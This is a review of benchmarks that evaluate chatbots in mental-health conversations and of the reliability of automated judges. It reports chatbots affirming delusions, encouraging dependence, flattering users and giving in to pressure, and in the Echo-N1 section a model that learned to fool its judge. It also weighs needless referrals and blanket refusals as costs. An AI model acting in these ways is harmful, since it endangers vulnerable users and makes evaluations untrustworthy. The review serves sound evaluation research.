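MindEval, which Pombal and colleagues at the healthcare company Sword Health published in November 2025, is closer to therapy than the other tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 plays 50 patients, and the model under test plays the clinician for 20 turns, counting both sides. People who acted as patients took about 20 minutes to get through a conversation of that length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then marks the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria:

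- clinical accuracy and competence
- ethical and professional conduct
- assessment of the patient and response to what they say
- the therapeutic relationship
- communication problems specific to AI, such as long-winded or unnatural replies

Clinical psychologists helped to write the criteria, which draw on the American Psychological Association's guidelines for supervising therapists.

To check the judge, four psychologists rated conversations between 20 simulated patients and three models. When comparing two models that had talked to the same patient, the judge agreed with an individual psychologist about which was better 56% to 77% of the time. The psychologists agreed with each other 53% to 76% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

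Pombal and colleagues also compared how the raters ranked all the conversations, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 between the judge and individual psychologists, and from 0.12 to 0.39 between one psychologist and another.

The judge is therefore about as good as another psychologist at this task. But the psychologists often disagreed with one another, so matching them is a modest achievement. Pombal and colleagues call values of 0.2 to 0.4 "moderate-to-high", a standard from machine translation research.

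None of the 12 models reached an average of 4 out of 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 3.83, followed by GLM-4.6 (3.76), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (3.68) and GPT-5 (3.60), and Qwen3-4B scored lowest at 2.16. The models did best on ethical conduct, where the highest score was 4.58, and worst on AI-specific communication, where the highest was 3.11.

Larger models weren't always better. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly higher than the 27B version. A version of Qwen3 235B that reasons before it replies scored much lower (2.82) than the version that doesn't (3.48).

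Pombal and colleagues found that models did worse on every criterion with patients who had severe symptoms than with patients overall, by up to 5%. About half of all the patients had severe symptoms, so the gap between them and the other patients is larger, and could be up to about 10%.

Even 10% is small compared with the drops Yang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that MindEval's severe patients still shared openly and accepted suggestions. This fits the idea that resistance is harder for models to handle than severe symptoms, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The psychologists' comments do suggest that severity causes specific problems. One psychologist complained that a model correctly recognised a patient's depression but then suggested something that isn't an evidence-based treatment for it.

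Scores also fell considerably on all five criteria when the conversations were 40 turns long. Pombal and colleagues question whether models can perform consistently as they process more text. Alternatively, the simulated patients may have run out of things to say. A patient who has accepted every suggestion by turn 20 gives the model little to respond to, and the model may start repeating itself. A test with patients who reveal something new in the second half would help distinguish these explanations.

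In the standard set-up, replies averaged more than ten sentences. When Pombal and colleagues limited them to fewer than four, the average score across models rose, but the best scores fell. This lends some support, at least for the weaker models, to Zhang and colleagues' idea that writing too much worsens results.

### What the four tests have in common

The most consistent finding is that models are slow to change an approach that isn't working. Zhang and colleagues describe models that repeat validation, Heo and colleagues describe models that repeat apologies and questions, and Yang and colleagues describe models that keep giving general advice after the client has rejected it. A psychologist in the MindEval study objected to stock language unconnected to the particular patient.

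Researchers disagree about which approach models get stuck in. In EMPA, the middle-ranked models mostly comfort for too long. The counsellors who advised Yang and colleagues saw models giving advice too early. The MindEval psychologists complained both that models kept patients in their comfort zone and that they supplied solutions without first asking patients for their own ideas. A general instruction to be more active, or more patient, would therefore fix one fault and worsen the other.

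Three of the tests also show that easy clients can hide differences between models. The strongest models in Yang and colleagues' study all scored close to 5 with average clients, and Heo and colleagues' seven models performed similarly with cooperative clients. In EMPA, the gap between the top three models and Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2 was clearer in challenging affective cases than in routine ones.

The sizes of the drops can't be compared, however, because a loss of 20 EPM-Q points, a 60% fall on a five-point scale and a 5% fall on a six-point scale measure different things, with different clients and judges. The same model can also look excellent on one benchmark and inadequate on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed about 85% of the average client's deficit in EMPA. In MindEval, it came first with 3.83 out of 6, but Pombal and colleagues concluded that even the leading models were probably unsuitable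 for mental health use.

GPT-4o, one of the few models to appear in more than one test, did poorly in both EMPA and Yang and colleagues' study. It dates from 2024, and newer models have since replaced even the leading ones in these tests. In every family with an older and a newer model on the EMPA leaderboard, the newer one scored higher. Seed, for example, rose from 43.1 in version 1.6 to 87.6 in version 2.0. Models from late 2026 would probably do better on the same cases than the models tested.

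EMPA may leave little room to measure further improvement. Claude 4.6 Opus averaged at least 4.4 units of work per reply, out of a maximum of about 5.2 under the scoring key, and received almost no penalties. The test by Yang and colleagues leaves much more room for higher scores, but its forced declines in mood may keep even an excellent model from scoring near the maximum.

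## Tests of crisis response and of harm that builds up over a conversation

A model can comfort someone and still harm them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of nine chatbots, gives the example of a user who keeps seeing the same white van on their street and feels that the driver is monitoring them because they are important. The chatbot replies that people often mistake awareness and intuition for paranoia. The user probably feels understood, so a judge scoring empathy might rate the reply highly. But the user may be becoming psychotic, and the chatbot has affirmed a delusion.

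A model can also miss a sign of danger, or recognise it but fail to mention any source of help. Tests of everyday support rarely reveal these failures, because most leave out high-risk cases and an average score would hide failures in a few cases.

Scores based on the client's reaction can reward the wrong reply. A safe reply to the user who fears the van takes the fear seriously without agreeing with the user's belief about the driver, and the user may well resent it.

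### What a single message can't show

Many safety tests send the model one message and score its reply. This is a reasonable way to check how the model responds to a plain statement of suicidal intent, but some harm takes several exchanges to develop.

Suppose a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) tells a chatbot that she has checked the cooker twice and asks whether it is really off. The chatbot assures her that it is, which is kind and almost certainly true. A judge who saw only this exchange would have no reason to object. But her relief soon fades and she asks again, and by the tenth reply, asking the chatbot has become part of her checking.

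*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is named for patterns like this, in which replies that would help most people reinforce the process that keeps a particular person unwell. The paper gives an example for each of five conditions.

| Condition | What the chatbot does | What happens over several exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | Agrees that the neighbours are watching the user | The user feels understood, shares more elaborate interpretations and becomes more convinced |
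| Mania | Responds with enthusiasm to plans that leave little time for sleep | The user does more, sleeps less and faces greater risks |
| Depression | Agrees with the user's harsh view of themselves, or treats withdrawal as understandable | The user feels seen but withdraws further |
| OCD | Reassures the user about contamination | The relief is short, so the user asks again and keeps checking |
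| Insecure attachment | Gives strong emotional reassurance when asked whether it really cares | The user relies on the chatbot more and seeks reassurance more often |

One-message tests also can't show whether a chatbot notices warning signs spread over a conversation. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that every chatbot platform it assessed for teenagers missed such signs, a failure it calls "missed breadcrumbs". The chatbots pursued side details or kept giving general advice when they should have urgently directed the teenager to professional help.

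The organisation's explanation is that chatbots process each message independently. This is doubtful, because a chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation along with each new message. The model probably receives all the signs but gives them too little weight.

### SIM-VAIL: thirty vulnerable users

To measure these loops, Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Its simulated users combine the five conditions in the table with six things that a user might want from a chatbot:

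- confirmation of a belief
- permission to do something risky
- reassurance that lets them avoid something
- a close or exclusive relationship with the chatbot
- agreement that their symptoms are trivial
- admiration for their suffering or their extreme state of mind

This makes 30 users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, with up to ten exchanges per conversation. Judge models then rated individual exchanges and whole conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 scales that three psychiatrists had selected. One scale covers concerning behaviour overall, and most of the others cover particular faults, such as reinforcing a harmful belief, encouraging dependence or giving inappropriate medical advice.

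Weilnhammer and colleagues found the most concerning chatbot behaviour with users who had psychosis or mania, and the least with users who had OCD. Chatbots did worst when users wanted admiration or a close relationship, and best when they wanted reassurance. Results also depended on how the user's condition combined with what they wanted. For example, behaviour towards users with OCD was generally less concerning, but not when they tried to become dependent on the chatbot or wanted permission for something risky.

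Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models did better than older ones, except for the Grok models.

Concerning behaviour also increased as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four groups, according to whether the scores stayed low, climbed gradually, jumped after the first exchange and stayed high, or rose and then fell. A test that ended after the first exchange could give much the same result for all four groups.

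A later part of the study gives an idea of how common serious problems were. The researchers looked for conversations in which a reply scored at least 7 out of 10 before the final exchange. This happened in 2 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations and in 516 (72%) of the other eight chatbots' 720.

That share is very high partly because the model playing the user is instructed to draw the chatbot towards a particular fault, for instance by inviting it to agree that other people can't be trusted. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, therefore cautions against reading the results as estimates of how often concerning conversations occur in ordinary use.

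Weilnhammer and colleagues also suggest that reducing one kind of harm could make another worse. Their evidence is that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged dependence or avoidance tended to differ from those in which it expressed stigma or endorsed harm to others. This shows that different users draw out different faults, but not that correcting one fault causes another. Testing that would require changing a model, for example to be less reassuring, and then measuring whether it became more dismissive.

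### What the doctors checked

Reviewers of the *Nature Medicine* paper asked for stronger human validation, so the researchers recruited 27 doctors, who gave 491 ratings of 375 exchanges. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* reports that the doctors rated the simulated users' messages 4.14 out of 5 for realism on average, and rated only 1% as clearly artificial.

The correlation between the doctors' ratings of concerning behaviour and the judge's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with one another, though neither correlation is high. Most of the doctors didn't disclose their specialty, and those who did were mainly in general practice, so psychiatrists might have agreed with one another more.

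The doctors saw single exchanges without the rest of the conversation, so their ratings support the judge's scores for single replies but can't confirm that it detects harm building up. The lead author, a psychiatrist, did the main human check on whole conversations, rating one of the three repetitions for every combination of user and chatbot. Agreement with the judge was good (0.73, where 1 is perfect), but a psychiatrist outside the project would have been a better choice.

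The scores that show concern rising have a similar gap. The judge rated each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so the rise means later replies look worse on their own. The woman who keeps asking about the cooker might get ten replies that each look harmless, and the scores would stay flat. Only the rating of the whole conversation could show that the chatbot had taken part in her checking.

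### Worse replies or more pressure?

Rising scores have at least two possible explanations. The conversation may gradually make the chatbot less cautious, or the user may ask for worse things later on. The first problem calls for a model that stays cautious throughout a conversation, and the second calls for one that can handle hard requests at any point.

SIM-VAIL ran two experiments on the conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7. In the first, it made the user's message before that reply calmer and had the chatbot reply again. The new replies were much less concerning, so the chatbots' worsening depended at least partly on what the user wrote.

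In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue. On a ten-point scale, the chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in the original version, and its fifth scored 0.42 points lower. One safer reply had a small but lasting effect.

Both experiments used the same 516 conversations, so their test statistics (38.3 and 9.3) are roughly comparable. They imply that, relative to its variability, the effect of calming the user was about four times as large as the effect of correcting the chatbot. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the calmer message came immediately before the reply the judge scored. Still, it suggests that pressure from the user explains more of the rise than the chatbot's earlier mistakes.

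Real users might respond better to a safer reply than the simulated users did, because the simulated users had instructions to keep pressing. The result gives developers a reason to check replies for early signs of trouble, though one correction probably won't make the rest of a conversation safe.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied how long three chatbots kept to safe limits in conversations with 50 simulated patients. Each conversation ran for up to 20 exchanges and ended at the first breach. A chatbot could breach the limits by making an absolute guarantee that everything would be fine, taking on the role of a professional, encouraging the patient to rely only on it, confirming a harmful belief, condoning self-harm or giving direct medical advice.

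Each patient pressured the chatbot in two ways. In the fixed version, the patient followed a planned path from everyday problems to demands that tested the chatbot's limits. In the adaptive version, the patient responded to any sign of softening in the chatbot's last reply.

| Chatbot | Breaches, fixed path | Breaches, adaptive | Average exchange of first breach, fixed path | Average exchange of first breach, adaptive |
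|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 88% | 8.69 | 4.02 |

Adaptive pressure hardly changed the overall breach rate, but the first breach came earlier, at exchange 4.64 on average instead of 9.21. Cheng and colleagues interpret the late breaches on the fixed path as a gradual erosion of the chatbots' boundaries.

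The average of about nine exchanges before a breach may largely reflect when the plan for the fixed path introduces pressure, rather than erosion of the chatbot's limits. One patient, a 24-year-old barista, spends the first six exchanges on busy shifts, tips and a difficult roommate, which gives the chatbot little chance to breach a limit. To measure erosion, the researchers would need to make the same demand at the start of one conversation and after nine friendly exchanges in another.

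MindEval provides some evidence that length itself matters, because scores fell in its longer conversations even though its patients were easy to work with.

About half of all breaches were absolute guarantees, and so was every breach with panic disorder patients. But each patient's profile has its own definition of a breach, based on that patient's weakness. If the panic disorder profiles mostly define a breach as a guarantee, that definition partly explains the 100% figure.

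These results seem to conflict with SIM-VAIL's, in which the models' behaviour was least concerning with users who wanted reassurance. Differences in scoring could explain much of this. Cheng and colleagues end the conversation and count it as a failure after one "you will definitely be fine", while SIM-VAIL's judge can give the same sentence a 3 out of 10. Reassurance may well be both the most common fault and one of the milder ones, at least when it happens only once.

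The study's validation is fairly limited. GPT-5.2 wrote the profiles, played the patients, planned the pressure and judged the replies. The researchers checked conversation logs by hand for a sample of 20 patients. Breaches were more common in Chinese than in English, so a model that passes in one language needs testing in the other.

### Newer models in obvious and less obvious crises

SIM-VAIL tested GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models, which were no longer current when the study came out. Transluce's evaluation shows more clearly how models have changed, because it covers models that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Its simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases.

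More than 30 clinical experts helped Transluce define and validate the 14 behaviours that its judges scored. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory, such as helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, far less often than GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, which did so in 69% to 82%. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often. But some of them still confirmed a delusion or encouraged a manic plan in more than a third of the conversations.

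Many of the remaining problems arose when users presented their situation as a practical task. A model that responds carefully to a statement of despair may still help with a story about suicide, or occasionally with a farewell note, even when earlier details suggest the user is writing about themselves.

In many of these cases the model detects that something is wrong. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the text anyway. This is better than supplying it without comment, as older models tended to do. But a test that only checked for a hotline number would pass a reply that gave the number underneath a farewell note.

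Transluce calls creative writing a grey area, and the right refusal rate is hard to determine. Novelists and bereaved people write about suicide, and a model that refused all requests for help with such writing would fail many people who were in no danger. A fair test therefore also needs similar requests from users who show no sign of personal risk.

### Apps and developer interfaces

Most researchers test models through the interface developers use to build software, but the public mostly uses apps, which can add instructions, safeguards and memories of earlier chats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two.

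Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the apps than through developer interfaces, apart from the apps' banners showing crisis resources. This makes results from developer interfaces more credible, since a company can't assume that its app corrects the faults they reveal. The banners still matter for tests of referral, because a model tested through the developer interface might not mention a hotline in a case where the app would have displayed one.

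Transluce couldn't make this comparison for the older models, which are now available only through developer interfaces. The apps for those models may have had safeguards that the test didn't include, so the improvement users experienced could be somewhat smaller or larger than the measured improvement.

To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic analysed real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns from them. Transluce also used human labelling and automated checks to validate its simulated users and judges. It has released the transcripts and more than a million judging results, so other researchers can check the scores. The arrangement depended on the cooperation of companies whose models Transluce was evaluating. Transluce has published a template of the legal agreements and disclosed the conditions.

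### Clinicians in the user's place

Simulated users may state their troubles too plainly to test whether a model can detect problems that users only hint at. The Seattle company mpathic instead used people for its suicide benchmark, published in May 2026. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, including explicit and subtle signs of risk. The company scored six leading models on how well they detected and interpreted the risk, and on helpful and harmful behaviour in their replies.

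Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the models handled explicit signs of risk fairly well, but almost all had trouble with subtler ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. The quality of advice also tended to decline in longer conversations.

All six models did worse on a second benchmark about eating disorders. Users in these conversations may describe their behaviour as dieting, discipline or fitness, so a dangerous request can look healthy. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, attributes the failures partly to training that makes models tend to agree with the user, and agreeing with a user who wants help to eat dangerously little is harmful.

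Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot in SIM-VAIL, but the same model also simulated the users, and Claude models did most of the judging. This overlap might have inflated its result. Its high score from mpathic's clinicians in the suicide test makes that less likely, although the two tests cover different risks.

Independent replication of mpathic's results would still be valuable. AI developers pay the company to improve how their models handle high-risk conversations, so it benefits commercially when tests show a need for this work.

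### Searching for the worst conversation

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) searches for conversations that make a model fail, rather than using a fixed set of users. It looks for seven kinds of harm, including blaming the client, encouraging dependence and treating normal emotions as a disorder. It also distinguishes four roles for the chatbot, depending on whether the chatbot or the client starts the harmful turn and whether the chatbot contributes directly or indirectly.

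A simulated client with one of 58 profiles talks to the model for up to ten turns. A judge then rates the harm from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 2, the program revises the client's approach and tries again, for up to five rounds.

All eight models failed nearly every time, with failure rates from 91.4% for MiniMax M2.5 to 99.7% for Gemma 4. These figures show that a persistent search can find some fault in almost any model. They don't measure how often ordinary users encounter faults, and they are too close to 100% to rank the models.

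The failure rates also don't show how serious the faults were. The search stops as soon as the judge gives a rating of 2, so a mild failure counts as much as a severe one. Lee and colleagues report strong agreement between the judge and human annotators, which supports the individual ratings but doesn't change what the failure rate means. The method is most useful to developers, who can read the failed conversations and look for patterns.

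Most models had failure rates at or near 100% for treating normal emotions as a disorder. This error is the opposite of missing a danger, so training a model only to be more alert to danger could make it worse.

### Missed referrals and needless ones

Scale AI, a company that provides training data and evaluations to AI developers, released a test called DistressBench in October 2026. According to *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), the test found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources.

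Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the user's distress but offered no referral, such as a suicide hotline, in about 35% of test conversations. Despite the title, the figure is a share of conversations, not chatbots, so it doesn't mean that the other 65% of chatbots are safe. The problem was worst in conversations with several turns, where the models tended to keep offering empathy instead of directing the user to help.

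This is compatible with Transluce's finding that newer models connect users with human support more often, because a rate can improve a lot and still be too low. The 35% could also understate the failures, since a reply can include a hotline number and still do harm.

A user in crisis can die if a chatbot fails to refer them to help. The chatbot may also be the only possible source of a referral, since most of the young people in RAND's survey who sought advice from chatbots had told nobody.

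Needless referrals can also do harm. The woman who can't face visiting her father in the care home might say, "I can't go on like this," meaning the guilt and the excuses. If the chatbot replies only with a crisis number, she may feel she has said something alarming and close the app, and a guarded client might not try again.

Needless referrals are also likely to outnumber useful ones, because most conversations involve no emergency. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings are in danger. A model that refers people readily might refer 95 of those 100, along with 990 of the 9,900 who are not in danger. A model with a higher threshold for referral might refer 65 of the 100 and 198 of the others.

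| Model | People in danger whom it refers | People in danger whom it misses | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95 | 5 | 990 |
| Relaxed | 65 | 35 | 198 |

The cautious model reaches 30 more people in danger but also makes 792 more needless referrals, or about 26 for each extra person reached. It is the better model if missing someone in danger is more than 26 times as bad as referring someone needlessly. With suicide at stake, most people would probably accept a much higher ratio.

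A needless referral does little harm if the model says in one sentence where to find help and then properly answers what the person said, but it does much more if the model ends the conversation or repeats the same helpline number after every message. So it makes sense for a model to mention help readily but be slow to end the conversation.

The chatbot could also ask the woman, "When you say you can't go on, do you mean the visits, or are you having thoughts of ending your life?", which would let her explain. A chatbot earns credit for asking on VERA-MH, a benchmark that Belli and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In a comparison of earlier tests, Weilnhammer and colleagues describe VERA-MH as having 10 simulated users, 150 conversations and five ratings. The ratings cover whether the chatbot detects risk, asks about it, takes appropriate action,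 responds supportively and keeps to safe boundaries.

Measuring these steps separately is more informative than a single referral rate, because a model that fails to detect risk needs different training from one that detects it and responds warmly but does not mention help. DistressBench found the second failure.

Whoever asks still has to use judgement, because a person in danger may deny it. An unsure therapist can arrange another appointment or ring the next day, while a chatbot usually has to wait for the user to come back. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* adds that the ethical codes, reporting laws and crisis protocols that govern therapists don't apply to chatbots. These are reasons for a chatbot to mention human help earlier than a therapist might.

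In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI argues that most evaluations have focused on emergencies, so less is known about how models handle other conversations. Its benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, covers a wider range, including everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI has an interest in how chatbots are tested, because it faces lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with its own. But its argument is sound, because a model that referred everyone to outside help would score well on a test of emergencies alone.

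## How far the simulated tests and automated judges can be trusted

Nearly all the results so far depend on one language model to play the client and another to score the conversation. A support model that scores well might be good at helping people, or it might just produce the kind of reply that the judge model rates highly.

### Whether EMPA's score follows the client's needs

Zhang and colleagues checked EMPA's scoring by changing one part of a conversation at a time to see whether the score moved as it should. The score they used, effective work, measures how far a single reply moves the client towards having no unmet needs.

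In the first test, the researchers took 251 replies that had done positive work, averaging 2.61 units. They kept each reply the same but edited the client's card so that a high-priority need became a low-priority one, and added matching preferences, such as a dislike of abstract jargon. They did not change the client's identity or history. The score fell in 72.5% of the pairs, and by 1.22 units on average across all 251.

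Most of the changes were small, however. The median was a fall of 0.17 units, so a minority of large falls produced most of the average. EMPA's arithmetic may partly explain the small changes. If the brother who sees no point in visiting his father stopped caring about comfort, his affective deficit would fall from 25 to 16, because priority accounts for 9 of the points, but his feelings would still be strong and hidden. If the judge rated the comforting reply as before, the reply's work would fall only from 2.43 units to 1.99.

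A more serious weakness is that the test used only replies that had first received a positive score. A judge's ratings vary somewhat from one run to the next, so some of these replies will have scored well partly by luck and will tend to score lower the second time, even if the client hasn't changed. Scoring the same replies again with the original cards would show how much of the fall comes from luck, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this.

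The second test kept the client and replaced 98 replies with flattering or showy ones, including emotional platitudes, motivational slogans, and over-interpretations of the client in psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of cases, by 4.36 units on average.

This test was fairly easy to pass, because the judge's instructions already require penalties for such replies. None of the replacements was designed to agree with a client's unfair belief, such as the brother's theory that his sister visits only to make him look bad, so the result is little evidence of how the judge handles that kind of flattery.

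Zhang and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to find out which ones matter. One reduced version combined the judge's ratings using fixed weights and ignored the ideal direction. They label the other version in their table as a judge model that scores replies directly, without detailed criteria.

| Scoring method | Needs changed: average change | Needs changed: scores that fell | Needs changed: scores that hardly moved | Flattering reply: average change | Flattering reply: scores that fell |
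|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EMPA scoring | −1.22 | 72.5% | 3.2% | −4.36 | 81.6% |
| Ratings without the ideal direction | −0.09 | 46.2% | 44.2% | −0.36 | 85.9% |
| Direct judge | −0.25 | 29.1% | 52.2% | +1.65 | 25.5% |

When the client's needs changed, 44.2% of the scores without the ideal direction hardly moved. In many pairs, then, the judge rated the reply much the same for a client with different needs, and the difference in the full score came from the formula. This is a good reason to keep the ideal direction in the score. But it also means the first test mostly confirms that the formula works as designed. A real person with those needs might not feel any less helped by the reply.

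EMPA's protection against flattery probably comes from the judge's written criteria rather than from the ideal direction. Without the ideal direction, the score still fell for 85.9% of the flattering replies, slightly more often than with full scoring. The average fall was much smaller, but the two versions may use different scales, so the sizes aren't directly comparable.

The most striking figure, the direct judge's average rise of 1.65 for flattering replies, may not mean that the judge rated those replies more favourably. The paper's text attributes the same numbers to the magnitude of a reply's score, which ignores whether points are positive or negative. A reply that loses 2 points on every need therefore has a larger magnitude (3.46) than one that earns 3 points on a single need (3). If the text is right, the rise could reflect heavy penalties, and it would not be evidence that judge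 models overrate flattering replies.

### What the human review can support

Human ratings could provide an outside check on the score. In the pilot where people imagined themselves as the client, Zhang and colleagues had them rate each turn on whether the model had picked up the unspoken intent, seemed emotionally attuned, and moved from sympathy to concrete help. But the raters disagreed with one another, and their own standards drifted over time.

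The paper gives neither the number of raters nor a measure of their agreement, so the pilot is not evidence for or against EMPA's score. The question about concrete help also differs from the judge's criteria, which give little credit for advice alone, so even raters who agreed perfectly with each other might have differed from the judge. An appendix refers readers to a reliability analysis of the scales, but the section it cites contains only the two tests and the ablation.

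Zhang and colleagues argue that empathy has no single right answer, so controlled changes are a better check than human ratings. Controlled changes can reveal that a score fails to account for the client, but they can't establish that it correctly measures what helps. Ye and colleagues avoided the role-playing problem by having 50 people rate conversations about their own problems. The judge models' ratings agreed only weakly with theirs.

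### Whether judges agree with professionals

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separately measures how a judge differs from professionals in its ranking of replies, its exact marks and its overall generosity. A judge that added a point to every mark would still rank the models correctly, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model is safe to release, or for any test with a pass mark, such as EMPA's test of success.

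In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 100 mental health professionals in the US rated answers to 100 real questions from an online counselling forum. Each question had four answers, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the therapist whose reply got the most votes on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing who or what had written it, which produced 2,000 sets of ratings.

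The professionals agreed well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Their ratings are therefore a more reliable standard than those in MindEval and SIM-VAIL, where the judges roughly matched clinicians who often disagreed among themselves.

Li and colleagues then gave nine judge models the same answers and criteria. Most judges were more generous than the professionals, and often gave model-written answers perfect or near-perfect marks for factual accuracy. All nine gave the lowest possible toxicity scores, even where professionals had flagged harmful or inappropriate content. When asked to pick out the problem sentences, most judges found none of the toxic or factually wrong sentences that at least two professionals had flagged.

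The evidence on rankings is weaker. Li and colleagues report that the judges' rankings diverged sharply from the professionals', except for GPT-5's. In their main example, the judges placed Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality, but the professionals had scored the two almost equally, at 3.26 and 3.28.

A second experiment tested whether automated judges could detect specific faults. Ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six faults, such as recommending a particular medication or sounding apathetic. Nine models answered every question, and five other professionals marked whether each answer contained the fault its question targeted. Eight judge models did the same, given a definition and an example of each fault.

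The judges were right 63% to 74% of the time. The published rates imply that only about 26% of the answers contained the fault, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 74% of the time. F1 is more informative here. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 0.50, and GPT-4 scored 0.35, while flagging every answer would have produced an F1 of about 0.42.

Different standards may explain part of the gap. The professionals counted suggesting a therapy technique as a fault, and they found it in 85% of GPT-5's answers to the questions designed to provoke it. A judge model might rate the same suggestion as helpful. *CounselBench* also covers only single answers. Newer judges may do better than these, though GPT-5, which was the best at ranking, had an F1 for detecting faults no higher than GPT-4.1's.

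### Recognising human language and recognising empathy

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang and colleagues asked judge models to decide whether a person or a language model had written a piece of conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42.1% of the time, GPT-5 43.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50.7%. Guessing would get about 50% if the test contained equal numbers of human and model texts. A model trained for the task reached about 90%, so the two kinds of text could be told apart.

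The same three models did even worse on a set of hard examples, with accuracies of 12.5% to 32.3%. These examples were strange outputs from a model that had learned to fool a judge during training, so the low accuracy is partly due to how the set was made. They are still a reason for caution about automated judges, because the judge's scores kept rising while the model's replies remained strange.

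These results cast doubt on scores for human-likeness, which Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both include in their scales. They are less relevant to judging empathy, since an obviously artificial reply can still be helpful.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it chose the more empathetic of two replies. It picked the preferred reply 88.8% of the time, and 92.0% when the candidates came from another model, Kimi K2. A choice counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the order of the replies was swapped. However, Zhang and colleagues had also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and grade replies for the related training data, which human annotators then checked. Some of its success may therefore reflect agreement with the preferences it applied to that data.

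Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge in *Echo-N1*'s version of the 30-case test, where it came first of the six models tested. It has the same score on the later EMPA leaderboard, where three newer models beat it, so any favouritism wasn't enough to keep it on top. But even slight favouritism could explain its lead of about one point over Qwen3 235B. The separate panel of four judge models also ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but that panel included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rescoring the same conversations with a judge from a company that had no model in the test would be a better check.

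### Narrower questions

Judges seem to agree with professionals more when the questions are narrow. An earlier study found very little agreement between judges and human raters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) suggests this may have been because the study used a ten-point scale and broad criteria that weren't tailored to a particular condition.

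*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgement into up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no. The judge receives one question at a time, starting with the most severe kinds of harm, and each answer determines the next question. With this method, agreement among clinicians was 0.77 after correction for chance, and judge models agreed with the clinicians at least as well. An earlier version gave the judge all the criteria at once, and it was impossible to tell why the judge had chosen a particular rating.

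The clinicians had calibrated their use of the criteria, which probably raised their agreement. The questions also cover only the safe handling of suicide risk. It's fairly easy to write a yes-or-no question about whether a chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts, but much harder to write one about whether it recognised the brother's unspoken grief.

Judges can also be too strict. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a judge that rates whole therapy conversations for clinical skills and safety problems. It found 90% of what experts had marked (a recall of 0.90), but its F1 was only 0.55, so more than half of what it marked was probably absent from the experts' ratings. Making every judge stricter would therefore correct some and make others worse.

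*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that LLM judges had moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but that agreement varied widely between tasks, criteria and models. A judge that grades medical answers well may therefore not be reliable for emotional support.

### How much 30 cases can tell

Even a perfect judge would give imprecise results with few cases. Zhang and colleagues trained a model, also called Echo-N1, from the 32-billion-parameter base model. They report that it passed 14 of the 30 cases (47%), while the base model passed none.

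A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

| Model | Cases passed out of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 83% to 99% |
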